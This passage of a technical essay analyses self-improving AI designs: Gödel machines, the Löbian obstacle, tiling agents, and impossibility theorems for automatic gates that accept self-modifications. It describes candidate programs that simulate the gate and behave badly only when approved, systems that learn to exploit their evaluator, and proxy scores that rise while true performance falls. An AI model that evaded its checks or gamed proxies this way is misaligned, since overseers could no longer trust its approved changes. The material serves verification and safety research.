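where $K$ is the number of available instructions and $l(w)$ is the number of instructions in $w$. Shorter techniques get higher probabilities. The search then runs in phases. In phase $i$ it tries every technique with $P(w) \geq 2^{-i}$ and allows each one up to $2^i P(w)$ steps, so the time limits double from one phase to the next.

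Suppose a technique $w$ would produce the required proof in $f$ steps. Phase $i$ gives it $2^i P(w)$ steps, so it succeeds in the first phase where $2^i \geq f/P(w)$. The probabilities of all techniques add up to at most 1, so phase $i$ takes at most about $2^i$ steps, and all the phases through $i$ take at most about twice as many. The total is therefore at most a small multiple of $f/P(w)$.

Theorem 5.1 states this in O-notation, which ignores constant factors. If a technique needs $f(k)$ steps for a task of difficulty $k$, the searcher needs $O(f(k))$ steps. The factor $1/P(w)$ doesn't depend on $k$, so it disappears from the formula, but the machine still has to spend the time. With 16 instructions and a technique 50 instructions long, the factor is

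$$\frac{1}{P(w)} = 16^{50} = 2^{200} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{60}.$$

If the technique runs for 1,000 steps, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about $5 \times 10^{37}$ years to reach it. Each additional instruction makes the search take 16 times as long.

Schmidhuber acknowledges this limitation. He calls the initial search "merely" optimal in the O-notation sense, and he expects the machine to do better by rewriting its own searcher. After the first success, it can also spend half its search time on techniques that build on the one that worked. But the original searcher has to find the first rewrite, so the full constant hidden by the O-notation applies to that search.

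The constant depends heavily on what the designer supplies at the start. Suppose 16 extra instructions, each of which replaces a common chain of steps, shorten the technique from 50 instructions to 10. The factor becomes $32^{10} = 2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, and the same computer finishes the search in about a second. The paper closes with the related practical question of which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them. A designer can't answer it with Theorem 5.1, because nobody knows how long the shortest useful technique is until somebody finds one.

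Two earlier designs by Marcus Hutter also rely on proof search. HSEARCH solves any well-defined problem about as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it, apart from an added constant that depends on the problem and may be enormous. A machine that did nothing would violate this guarantee, so it isn't vacuous. AIXI(t,l) chooses actions to earn reward. After a long set-up phase, it runs up to $2^l$ programs at every step and follows the one with the highest proven estimate of its own future reward. Neither design can rewrite its proof searcher, so their constants are permanent, and Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown at far more than $10^{1000}$. A Gödel machine could in principle remove such slowdowns, and he suggests using either design as its initial problem solver. However, its own searcher has a constant of the same kind, and with a set of 16 instructions, a proof technique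 about 830 instructions long is enough to bring that constant to $10^{1000}$.

### Stated limits and answers to objections

Schmidhuber acknowledges that, because of Gödel's 1931 result, even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements that it can't prove are useful. A machine with limited time and memory must also ignore those whose proofs would take too much of either to find. For some environments and utility functions, no target theorem is provable. He thinks these limits shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much either if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. This is hard to accept as a general claim, because engineers often adopt changes that did well in tests but that nobody has proved useful. A Gödel machine can't do that unless its axioms let it prove from the test results that the change is useful.

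Schmidhuber also says in the paper that formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world, because the machine only needs the standard axioms of probability and a utility function defined as an expected value. He points out that machine learning researchers routinely prove theorems about random environments.

A proof about expected reward doesn't require certainty about what will happen, but it still depends on assumptions about which environments are possible and how likely they are. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot searches for hidden petrol depots, and the axioms assume that the world is unlikely to respond in ways that are hard to compute. If that assumption is wrong, the robot's proofs may lead it to make bad changes. Proofs may also be hard to obtain. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof requirement with statistical tests, citing this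 difficulty in systems that people evaluate through noisy observations.

The first self-change may replace the proof searcher, which raises the question of what prevents later changes from being destructive. Schmidhuber replies that the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful for all the later changes it sets up. He says the machine also doesn't need a separate level for improving its improver, because this single proof covers all levels at once.

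The target theorem takes later changes into account, since it compares expected reward over the machine's whole remaining life. But a higher expected total doesn't mean that every later change is good. Suppose a rewrite installs a faster but less reliable gate for accepting changes. With probability 90% the machine gains 100 units of reward, and with probability 10% the new gate accepts a bad change and the machine loses 200 units. The expected gain is $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 200 = 70$, so the target theorem can be true even though a destructive change may follow. Taking later changes into account also makes the proof much harder, because it has to cover everything the successor will do, including changes the successor makes based on its own proofs. Whether a formal theory can justify trusting those proofs is a separate, difficult problem.

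### Which of the paper's claims are proved?

Claims marked "proved" in the table are architectural claims that need no further premise.

| Claim | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Only *check* can start a rewrite. | Proved | The specification allows no other route. A builder must still make sure that the hardware doesn't either. |
| The machine ignores improvements that it can't prove. | Proved | *Check* requires a target theorem. |
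| The initial searcher is optimal up to a constant factor. | Proved | The factor is $1/P(w)$, which can exceed $10^{60}$. |
| Every self-change is better than waiting for an alternative. | Conditional | The axioms must be sound. Consistency is not enough. |
| The machine won't adopt a bogus utility function. | Conditional | The axioms must be sound, and the present utility function must not favour the swap. |
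| Later self-changes won't be destructive. | Conditional | With sound axioms, the expected total is higher, but individual changes can still do harm. |
| In the lever example, the machine can prove that it should abandon its set-up phase. | Conditional | The axioms must describe the lever and its rewards. |
| The machine will improve itself during its lifetime. | Empirical | A useful proof must exist, and the searcher must reach it in time. |
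| The machine will remove huge constant slowdowns. | Empirical | The original searcher has to find the first such rewrite. |
| Formal proof search works in the uncertain real world. | Empirical | The environment axioms must fit the world, and useful proofs must be affordable. |
| If the machine can't find a good rewrite, humans won't find one either. | Empirical | People can use other axioms, or rely on tests. |

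## Can a design trust the successor it would build?

A Gödel machine may replace its own proof searcher, and the new searcher then decides which later changes to accept. Before installing it, the machine must prove that those later decisions will leave it better off. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes such a proof much harder to get than Schmidhuber's description suggests. This difficulty follows from the machine's rule for accepting changes, so it could be discovered without building the machine.

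### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a formal theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so numbers can encode them, and $T$ can express statements about its own proofs. The formula $\Box\varphi$ is the statement in $T$'s language that $T$ proves $\varphi$, and $T \vdash \varphi$ means that $T$ does prove $\varphi$.

People who rely on $T$ believe $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$. In words, if $T$ proves something, it is true. Löb showed that $T$ can prove this only for statements that it already proves:

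$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

Suppose $\varphi$ is the false statement $0=1$. Then $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ means that $T$ does not prove $0=1$, i.e. that $T$ is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that if $T$ proves its own consistency, it also proves $0=1$. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* trace it to the end of Gödel's 1931 paper, where he claimed that no sufficiently strong, consistent theory with listable axioms can prove its own consistency.

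The general theorem follows from the special case in four steps:

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom, and call the result $T^*$.
2. $T^*$ proves both "not $\varphi$" and $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, so it proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$.
3. If $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, then adding "not $\varphi$" to $T$ cannot cause a contradiction. $T^*$ can carry out this simple argument, so $T^*$ proves its own consistency.
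4. By Gödel's second theorem, $T^*$ is therefore inconsistent. Since "not $\varphi$" contradicts $T$, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

Löb's theorem can be useful. *Math for AI safety* applies it to two copies of FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Let $\varphi$ be "both copies cooperate". If the theory proves $\varphi$, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes $\varphi$ true. The theory can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it proves $\varphi$, and both copies cooperate. This argument needs only one instance of "if provable, then true", but an agent choosing a successor needs many at once, for statements the successor has yet to come up with.

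### How the obstacle arises

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a simplified agent with a default action, which could be to do nothing. A proposer that the designers don't fully trust suggests alternatives, and a gate accepts an alternative only if it comes with a proof in the theory $T$ that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. One possible action is to install a successor with the same structure, whose gate uses a theory $T'$.

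The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. If it could work them all out in advance, it would have little use for a more capable successor. Researchers call reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. It requires a general argument like this one:

1. The successor's code shows that it will always take either its own default action or an action that $T'$ proves to be at least as good.
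2. Whatever $T'$ proves is true.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its own default, whatever it observes.
4. The successor's default is at least as good as the agent's.
5. So installing the successor is at least as good as the agent's default, and the gate can accept it.

The designers could use the same argument to justify building the first agent, because they believe that $T$ is sound. But the agent can act only on what $T$ proves, so $T$ would have to prove step 2. If the successor also uses $T$, then $T$ must prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every $\varphi$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves every statement, including $0=1$.

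Narrowing step 2 doesn't help. Suppose the agent assumes only that $T$ is right whenever it proves that an action is at least as good as the successor's default. Löb's theorem applies to these statements too, so $T$ would prove that every action is at least as good as the default. The default would be the worst policy available, and the gate would accept anything.

In an ordinary theory that lacks step 2, the argument fails and the agent can't approve even a plainly safe successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Humans can do something here that the machine can't, contrary to what Schmidhuber (2005) suggested about the limits of provability. They can reason outside $T$, judge $T$ to be sound, and approve the successor on that basis.

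### Weaker and weaker successors

The simplest way around this problem is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can justify a successor that uses $T_6$, because $T_7$ includes the axiom that whatever $T_6$ proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, since no theory in the list has such an axiom about itself. All of the theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of infinite set so large that ZFC can't prove it exists.

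This limits the agent to a fixed number of rewrites. If it starts from $T_7$, it can make seven before it reaches $T_0$, where it can't justify another in this way. The designer could start much higher, but an agent that began with $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$ and rewrote itself once a second would run out in less than 12 days. Each successor could also prove less than its predecessor, even though the system is meant to improve.

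### Putting off a task forever

A designer might instead look for a looser form of self-trust. To show what can go wrong, Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for somebody to press a certain button at some point, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice again with the same code.

Suppose the agent trusts its own future reasoning. If it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or find a proof that waiting again is just as good. Because it trusts that any such proof would be correct, it concludes that the button will eventually be pressed in either case. It therefore judges waiting to be as good as pressing, and waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

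An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button immediately. Its default is to press, and it can't justify waiting because it can't prove that its future self will be right. The Löbian obstacle thus protects it from the paradox, and a repair that removes the obstacle may also remove the protection. Moser and colleagues describe the aim of this research as finding conditions under which an agent can reason about its successors without inconsistency or conservatism.

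The paradox can also arise in systems that don't rely on formal proofs. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that reasons about itself with probabilities, partly to get around the Löbian obstacle. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it is subject to the paradox in almost the same form.

### The Gödel machine's proof searcher

A Gödel machine could change only the order in which its proof searcher tries techniques, keeping the same axioms, utility function and rule for accepting changes. The new order would lead the machine to useful rewrites sooner, but to prove that this is a benefit, it has to show that the rewrites the new searcher accepts will be improvements. Its only evidence is that the new searcher will have proved them useful from the same axioms. This is step 2 with $T' = T$, and Fallenstein and Soares conclude that Gödel machines run into the Löbian obstacle.

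Defenders of the design can reply that the target theorem doesn't involve soundness. It compares the expected rewards from switching and not switching, and a direct comparison may be possible without any general trust in proofs. This is right for some rewrites. Consider the earlier example of a machine with a long set-up phase in a world where pressing a lever always brings reward. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left, pressing the lever brings 1 unit per step, and no program can get more than that. If we ignore installation time, switching now brings 1,000 units, while waiting even one step brings at most 999, whatever the searcher finds later. The machine can therefore prove that switching now is better without knowing whether its future proofs will be true.

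Fallenstein and Soares argue against direct comparison. A machine that doesn't switch keeps its current theory, which can't prove its own consistency. The machine therefore can't rule out that its searcher will later find a contradiction, use it to "prove" an arbitrary rewrite useful, and happen to install the best program possible. They conclude that the machine can never prove that an alternative is strictly better than staying as it is. The lever example suggests that this conclusion is too strong, because waiting can lose reward that even the luckiest later rewrite can't recover.

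The reply doesn't work for the change to the proof searcher, though. Suppose the old and new searchers would find the same later rewrites, but the new one would find them in half the time. This helps only if the rewrites are good, since harmful ones would do more damage if they arrived sooner. Direct comparison therefore works when the machine can calculate a benefit without relying on later proofs, as it often could for changes to its problem solver. It could also work for a faster searcher if the time saved went to the problem solver and later rewrites arrived exactly as before.

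This matters because Schmidhuber relies on rewrites of the searcher to remove the enormous constant in the initial search time. He thought the proof for a faster searcher subroutine might be easy, but it now looks harder. Fallenstein and Soares have shown that the natural argument for such a rewrite fails, though not that every argument must fail. A machine that could foresee the particular rewrites its new searcher would find might prove each of them useful, but it could then install them directly, without the new searcher.

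The procrastination paradox is less of a threat to the machine as Schmidhuber specified it. His axioms don't include self-trust, and the target theorem requires a strict improvement, whereas the paradox shows only that waiting is as good as acting. The machine also has a last step $T$, and if its axioms specify $T$, the machine can't postpone a task past it. A builder would lose the first two protections by adopting his relaxed version, which replaces $>$ with $\geq$, and adding an axiom of self-trust to get past the Löbian obstacle. The added axiom would also make the theory inconsistent, so the gate could accept anything.

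### Chains of trust that don't run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, gave this line of research its name. A property of an agent "tiles" if each version passes it on to the next, the way a pattern repeats across a tiled floor. The paper discusses the descending theories above and some more ambitious alternatives.

A related result by Fallenstein, also from 2013, removes the limit on the number of rewrites. It gives an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is sound for a restricted class of statements, those of the form "for every $\ell$, condition $\psi(\ell)$ holds", where a program can check the condition for any given $\ell$. An example is "up to time $\ell$, the AI does not destroy the world". The button agent's goal doesn't have this form, because it requires something to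 happen at *some* time.

Fallenstein and Soares sketch how an agent could use this sequence to compare expected rewards. Let $u_a(t)$ and $u_d(t)$ be the expected rewards at step $t$ from a proposed action and from the default, both between 0 and 1. Multiply each by a discount factor $\gamma_t$, chosen so that the factors have a finite sum. The proposed action is then at least as good as the default exactly when, for all $N$ and $M$,

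$$\sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma_t u_a(t) + \sum_{t=N+1}^{\infty} \gamma_t \;\geq\; \sum_{t=0}^{M} \gamma_t u_d(t).$$

The left side gives the proposed action the maximum reward at every step after $N$, and the right side gives the default no reward after step $M$. If the rewards and discount factors are computable fractions with a computable sum, a program can check any single case. The whole comparison therefore has the required form, but only if the agent discounts the future and its environment is computable.

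*Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares several partial solutions. Two, called waterfalls, form endless chains in which each agent trusts a slightly different successor. A third, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust exact copies of itself, but only for some of its goals.

| Approach | Löbian obstacle | Procrastination paradox | Main cost |
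|---|---|---|---|
| Ever weaker theories | Avoided for a fixed number of rewrites | Delay ends when the theories run out | Each successor can prove less |
| Marcello's Waterfall | Avoided | Not avoided | The agent must modify itself at every step |
| Consistency Waterfall | Avoided | Avoided | The agent must modify itself at every step |
| Model polymorphism | Avoided | Avoided | The agent can't rely on a copy's answer to its current decision |

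Even the solutions that avoid both problems have strange consequences. Suppose an agent proves a difficult statement, runs short of memory, and writes the result in a notebook. When it reads the note a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the statement, but in most of these designs it can't conclude that the statement is true. Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "I proved this" as if it were "this is true". That makes the notebook usable, according to *Vingean Reflection*, but it doesn't remove the original obstacle. Many agents with strict safety requirements would also shut themselves down, because they can't prove they will remain safe if they keep running.

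In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented part of this work in software. They added a principle of the form "if this is provable, then it is true" to HOL4, a program for checking proofs in higher-order logic. They assumed that a large cardinal exists, which let them build a model of the logic within the logic, and they needed an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals to extend the method to cover model polymorphism. Few mathematicians would worry about these assumptions. But the work concerns what a proof checker can justify, and it doesn't provide an agent that finds useful rewrites.

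Other researchers have given up on full certification. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a consistent system can't prove its own soundness and aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. A time limit helps in principle, because a successor can find only finitely many proofs before the limit and a predecessor could check them all. But checking them case by case would require the predecessor to carry out the successor's whole search in advance.

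### Trust without proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. The paper defines an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance.

The paper's agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. If its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, it can't gain by modifying itself. The paper acknowledges that this result is not very satisfying, because a single calculation leaves no later decision for the agent to trust.

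In the other version, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately, so it has to reason about decisions it hasn't made yet. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory in between. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, pressing red is the better choice now, so it may get \$5 instead of \$10. It could gain by rewriting itself, so the theorem has to assume that no such problems arise.

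The main theorem also assumes that each self-modification changes the response to exactly one observation and can't trigger further modifications. It assumes, too, that the agent can judge the value of its future best choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present their results as mathematical sketches.

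The theorem shows that, under these assumptions, the agent has no reason to prefer changing itself, so it does not justify self-improvement. A self-improving system needs reasons to accept some changes. One of the most obvious is that a rewrite could let the system think faster, as with the change to the Gödel machine's proof searcher, but the assumption that only outward behaviour matters excludes this reason.

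The chess assumption requires an agent to know the consequences of its own calculations before doing them. Demski and colleagues hope to replace it with a realistic account of limited reasoning, starting from logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet settled, and revises them so that no simple, fast betting strategy can exploit it indefinitely. It can reason about itself in useful ways, but its early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a problem for an agent that is supposed to act on its initial beliefs. Demski and colleagues list conditions that they think might lead to a better tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one.

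A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to relax the chess assumption. If the agent's estimate of its future choice is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, then no self-modification looks better than the best ordinary action by more than $\varepsilon$. The manuscript argues that this error averages to zero as the agent learns, given further conditions on how it learns and how its decisions affect one another. Even if the proofs are correct, a long-run average of zero allows occasional large errors, and a single bad self-modification may be permanent. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences.

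### Checking a design for this fault

A reviewer can check for the Löbian obstacle in any design whose gate accepts changes only on proof. The obstacle arises if the successor's gate will use the same theory as the current one and the case for installing the successor depends on decisions that the new gate has yet to make. Because the obstacle comes from the architecture, better hardware or a better proposer won't remove it. It affects fewer designs than the undecidability of improvement, which also applies to gates that don't use proofs.

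By itself, the obstacle makes a design less useful but not more dangerous, since a machine that can't justify a change keeps its old code. Reviewers should be more suspicious of attempts to get around it. If a proposal just states that the system will trust its successors' reasoning, the reviewer should ask which theory justifies that trust and work through the button example using that theory. A designer can also avoid the problem by making the gate permanent and letting the system rewrite everything else, but then the system can never improve its own proof search, which is the limitation Schmidhuber criticised in Hutter's designs.

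Systems that accept changes based on tests, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, don't need a proof that their successors will choose well, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle for them. Fallenstein and Soares expect similar problems outside proof-based systems. The button example gives some support for this, but they don't demonstrate that the problems occur in systems that rely on tests. Whether a successor that passed its tests will make good changes is an empirical question.

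Solving the problem of self-trust would not have prevented the harmful rewrite in the block-copy example, because the machine would still depend on its axioms about the world.

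## Can a proof show that a proposed design must fail?

The Löbian obstacle affects only gates that accept changes on the basis of a proof. Moser and colleagues prove a limit that covers every automatic gate, including test suites and reward models, as long as the gate always stops and returns a decision. If candidates can be arbitrary programs, no such gate is both reliable (it never accepts a change that is not an improvement) and non-conservative (it never rejects or misses a real improvement). A reviewer can use this theorem to refute some claims about what a design will do before anyone builds it, but the design may still be useful even if those claims are false.

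### A candidate that does the opposite

The proof uses a simple true score. A program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it stops and outputs 1. It scores 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. A candidate $q$ improves on the current program $p$ if $q$ scores higher.

Suppose that somebody has a gate $V$ that is both reliable and non-conservative. Let $p$ be a program that immediately outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now consider a candidate $q$ that runs the gate on the pair $(p,q)$ and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

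$$\varphi_q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V(p,q)=1 \text{ (accept)},\\ 1 & \text{if } V(p,q)=0 \text{ (reject)}. \end{cases}$$

Here $\varphi_q(0)$ is the output of $q$ on input 0. The gate always stops, so it must either accept or reject $q$. If it accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$, so the gate is not reliable. If it rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is conservative.

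This program has to refer to its own code. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist, even though the self-reference may look circular. Turing's argument about the halting problem uses a similar reversal.

The same proof works for many other scores, including success rates on a benchmark and expected rewards in a simulated world. The score must depend only on what a program does, not on how its text is written, and one possible behaviour must score higher than another. The candidate then imitates the worse behaviour if the gate accepts it and the better one if the gate rejects it. The proof also covers designs that divide the work among several agents, such as a proposer, a reviewer and a coordinator, because a single program can simulate the whole team.

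For a single candidate program, this is close to an older result. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide a question about what other programs compute if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Once $p$ is fixed, "is $q$ better than $p$?" is such a question. Moser and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and don't claim any new mathematical techniques. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. This resembles a familiar practical problem, in which a system that learns to predict its evaluator can start to exploit it. They also extend the argument to a task that Rice's theorem doesn't cover.

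### Looking for just one improvement

A self-improving system may not need to judge every candidate correctly. It could instead use a searcher that finds one improvement whenever the proposer offers any. The searcher can read the proposer's code but may pick only from the proposer's list. Moser and colleagues prove that no searcher that always stops can do this for all proposers, even though the task looks easier than judging every candidate.

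The proof uses a proposer whose first suggestion is a program $q$ and whose other suggestions are all $p$, the current program. When $q$ runs, it computes which program the searcher would choose from this list. It outputs 0 if the searcher would choose $q$, and 1 otherwise.

If the searcher chooses $q$, $q$ scores 0 and the choice is not an improvement. If the searcher doesn't choose $q$, $q$ scores 1 and the list contains an improvement. The searcher has then either returned nothing and missed it, or returned $p$, which is no better than $p$.

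The theorem applies to searchers that must work with every possible proposer. The problem may be easy for a searcher built for one proposer. For example, if someone has already established that a proposer's fifth suggestion improves on the current program, the searcher can return that suggestion.

### Randomness, secrecy and memory

The first theorem also limits gates that flip coins, even though a candidate can't as easily predict their verdicts and do the opposite. Suppose a gate accepts each real improvement with probability at least 2/3 and any other change with probability at most 1/3. If it stops after every possible sequence of coin flips, then the number of sequences for a given pair of programs is finite, so an ordinary program can try them all and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. For example, if the gate flips three coins and accepts after 6 of the 8 possible results,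 that probability is 3/4. A new gate that accepts whenever the probability is at least 1/2 would always be right and use no randomness. The first theorem rules out this new gate, so the random gate can't exist either.

Keeping the gate's code secret also doesn't restore the guarantee. A proposer that can't read the code can't deliberately write the candidate that defeats the gate, but that candidate still exists, so the gate is not correct for all programs. Secrecy can protect against a particular proposer for a while, but every accepted or rejected change gives the proposer some information about the gate, and published reviewer comments give it more.

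Moser and colleagues also consider a proposer that gets no feedback and can't model the gate. They write that this restriction blocks the self-referential construction, but it only prevents the proposer from building the bad candidate on purpose. A proposer that lists every possible program in order of length uses no information about the gate and will still eventually list the bad candidate. Limiting the proposer's information therefore isn't enough to restore a guarantee about every candidate, so a designer has to limit which programs it can suggest.

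A gate that changes with experience has the same problem, because for each state of its memory there is a candidate that defeats it in that state. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because they apply only to procedures that a program can carry out. Somebody would have to test whether human approval would be more accurate.

### Fixed budgets

The guarantee holds again if the system limits its search in advance. Suppose the searcher considers at most $B$ proposals, allows the proposer at most $T_E$ steps to write each one, and runs each candidate for at most $T$ steps. It replaces the true score with a proxy score, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 within $T$ steps and 0 otherwise. The searcher computes the current program's proxy score, tries the candidates in order, and returns the first one that scores higher.

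This procedure always stops. Any proposal it returns is an improvement as measured by the proxy score. It finds an improvement whenever the first $B$ proposals contain one and the proposer writes all $B$ in time. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the searcher can calculate them before it starts.

The earlier trick no longer works because the candidate would have to run the searcher inside itself. The searcher runs candidates for up to $T$ steps, so a candidate that repeats this work can't finish within $T$ steps. It gets a proxy score of 0, and the searcher rejects it. With more time, the candidate would reach this rejection in its own run of the searcher and output 1. That would make it a real improvement by the original true score, but the searcher's guarantee covers only the proxy score.

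For agents that act in an environment, the corresponding result requires more than a time limit. Moser and colleagues prove it for finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, limited computation in each round, and probabilities and rewards that a program can calculate as exact fractions. If the probabilities and rewards can be any computable real numbers, no program can always tell whether one score is higher than another or equal to it. A gate can still accept a candidate when an approximation shows that it leads by a chosen margin, but the gate will miss smaller improvements.

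### A rising proxy score and a falling true score

Even a gate that is always right about the proxy score can approve a long decline. In an example based on Moser and colleagues' construction, a system has six tasks. Its true score is the number of tasks it would eventually solve, while its proxy score counts only those it solves within the time limit. Starting from program $p_0$, it goes through three updates:

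| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $p_0$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $p_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast and turns another slow solution into a failure. The gate accepts all three updates because the proxy score rises each time. Over the three updates, the proxy score rises from 0 to 3 and the true score falls from 6 to 3.

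This can happen without a hostile proposer or a program that refers to the gate. Comparing the two scores only at the end would also miss the problem, since both are 3 by then. Catching it requires testing earlier versions with a longer time limit and comparing the results. Moser and colleagues recommend using a short limit for routine updates and periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

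In the general version of this example, there are $2k$ tasks and $k$ updates, and the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$. This proves that correct decisions about a proxy can add up to serious harm. Finding out how often real proposers make such trades would require empirical evidence.

### Does a limited lifetime solve the problem?

Schmidhuber had already considered Rice's theorem as an objection to the Gödel machine. He replied that the theorem concerns functions with infinite domains, and that such functions are irrelevant to a typical machine, which will process only a limited number of events in its limited lifetime. The result on fixed budgets partly supports him, because if nothing after step 1,000,000 matters, running a program for 1,000,000 steps determines its score.

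But a useful gate has to decide much sooner than that. Suppose the machine has 1,000,000 steps left and the gate takes at most 1,000. A candidate can run a copy of the gate on itself, which might take a few thousand steps, and then use its remaining steps to behave badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. The argument against reliable, non-conservative gates therefore still applies, even though no program runs forever. A gate that was right about every candidate would need roughly as much time as the lifetime it was judging, which would leave little of that lifetime to improve. Schmidhuber's reply removes the undecidability but leaves a practical limit almost as severe.

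Proofs can help in many cases. Schmidhuber describes the Gödel machine as replacing slow tests, where possible, with much faster proofs of their results. The machine can't do this for every candidate, but Schmidhuber never claimed it was non-conservative, so the theorem doesn't refute his design.

### How much does a proof-based gate miss?

A gate that accepts changes only with a proof in a fixed, sound theory is reliable, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements. Their argument uses the simple score from the first theorem and considers all pairs of a current program $p$ and a candidate $q$. With the steps written out, it runs as follows:

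1. A program can list every pair that the gate could accept, by generating all possible proofs in order.
2. No program can list every pair in which $q$ is a real improvement. If one could, its entries for a fixed $q$ that outputs 1 would give a list of all programs with score 0. Another program can list those with score 1, by running all programs side by side and noting which ones output 1. Any given program would eventually appear on one of the two lists, so its score would be decidable. Rice's theorem rules this out.
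3. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a program could list those first and then everything that the gate accepts. This would be a complete list of the real improvements, which step 2 says is impossible.

The result counts missed pairs across all possible current programs, so it is less discouraging than it sounds. Under this simple score, the difficulty is proving that the current program fails, since it may run forever without anyone being able to prove that it does. If the current program plainly outputs 0, a record of a better program outputting 1 is enough to prove the improvement, so a gate could accept every improvement on that program. With a more demanding score, such as 1 for correct answers on all inputs and 0 otherwise, a proof-based gate misses infinitely many improvements even on a program that plainly fails.

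The number of missed programs is also a poor measure of how much performance the system loses. Every program has infinitely many variants that behave identically, because one can keep adding instructions that do nothing. A gate could therefore miss many variants of an improvement and still accept one that is just as good. To find out whether a proposed machine would lose something valuable, a reviewer has to look at the changes the machine is likely to need.

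### Training on one's own output

A second impossibility result concerns models that learn from text they have generated themselves. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models As Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, represent real data as a probability distribution $P$ and the model in round $t$ as another distribution, $Q_t$. The next model learns to reproduce the mixture

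$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)Q_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the share of fresh outside data. If $\alpha_t = 0.1$, for example, 10% of the training data comes from outside and the model generates the other 90%.

With no outside data, rare material tends to disappear. Suppose a phrase has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each new model learns from 1,000 samples of its predecessor's output. The chance that the first set of samples lacks the phrase is $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. If it does, a model that copies its samples closely won't produce the phrase, so later models can't relearn it. Zenil and colleagues argue that the expected diversity of the output keeps falling in this way. They also argue that random training errors build up as the share of outside data approaches zero, because there is less real data to pull the model back toward $P$. Training several models on each other's output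 doesn't prevent this, though it may slow the decline.

If the outside share $\alpha_t$ instead stays at 0.1 and each model learns its mixture perfectly, the starting error shrinks by 10% per round, and only about 0.5% of it remains after 50 rounds. Zenil and colleagues state in their Theorem 5 that collapse requires $\alpha_t$ to go to zero.

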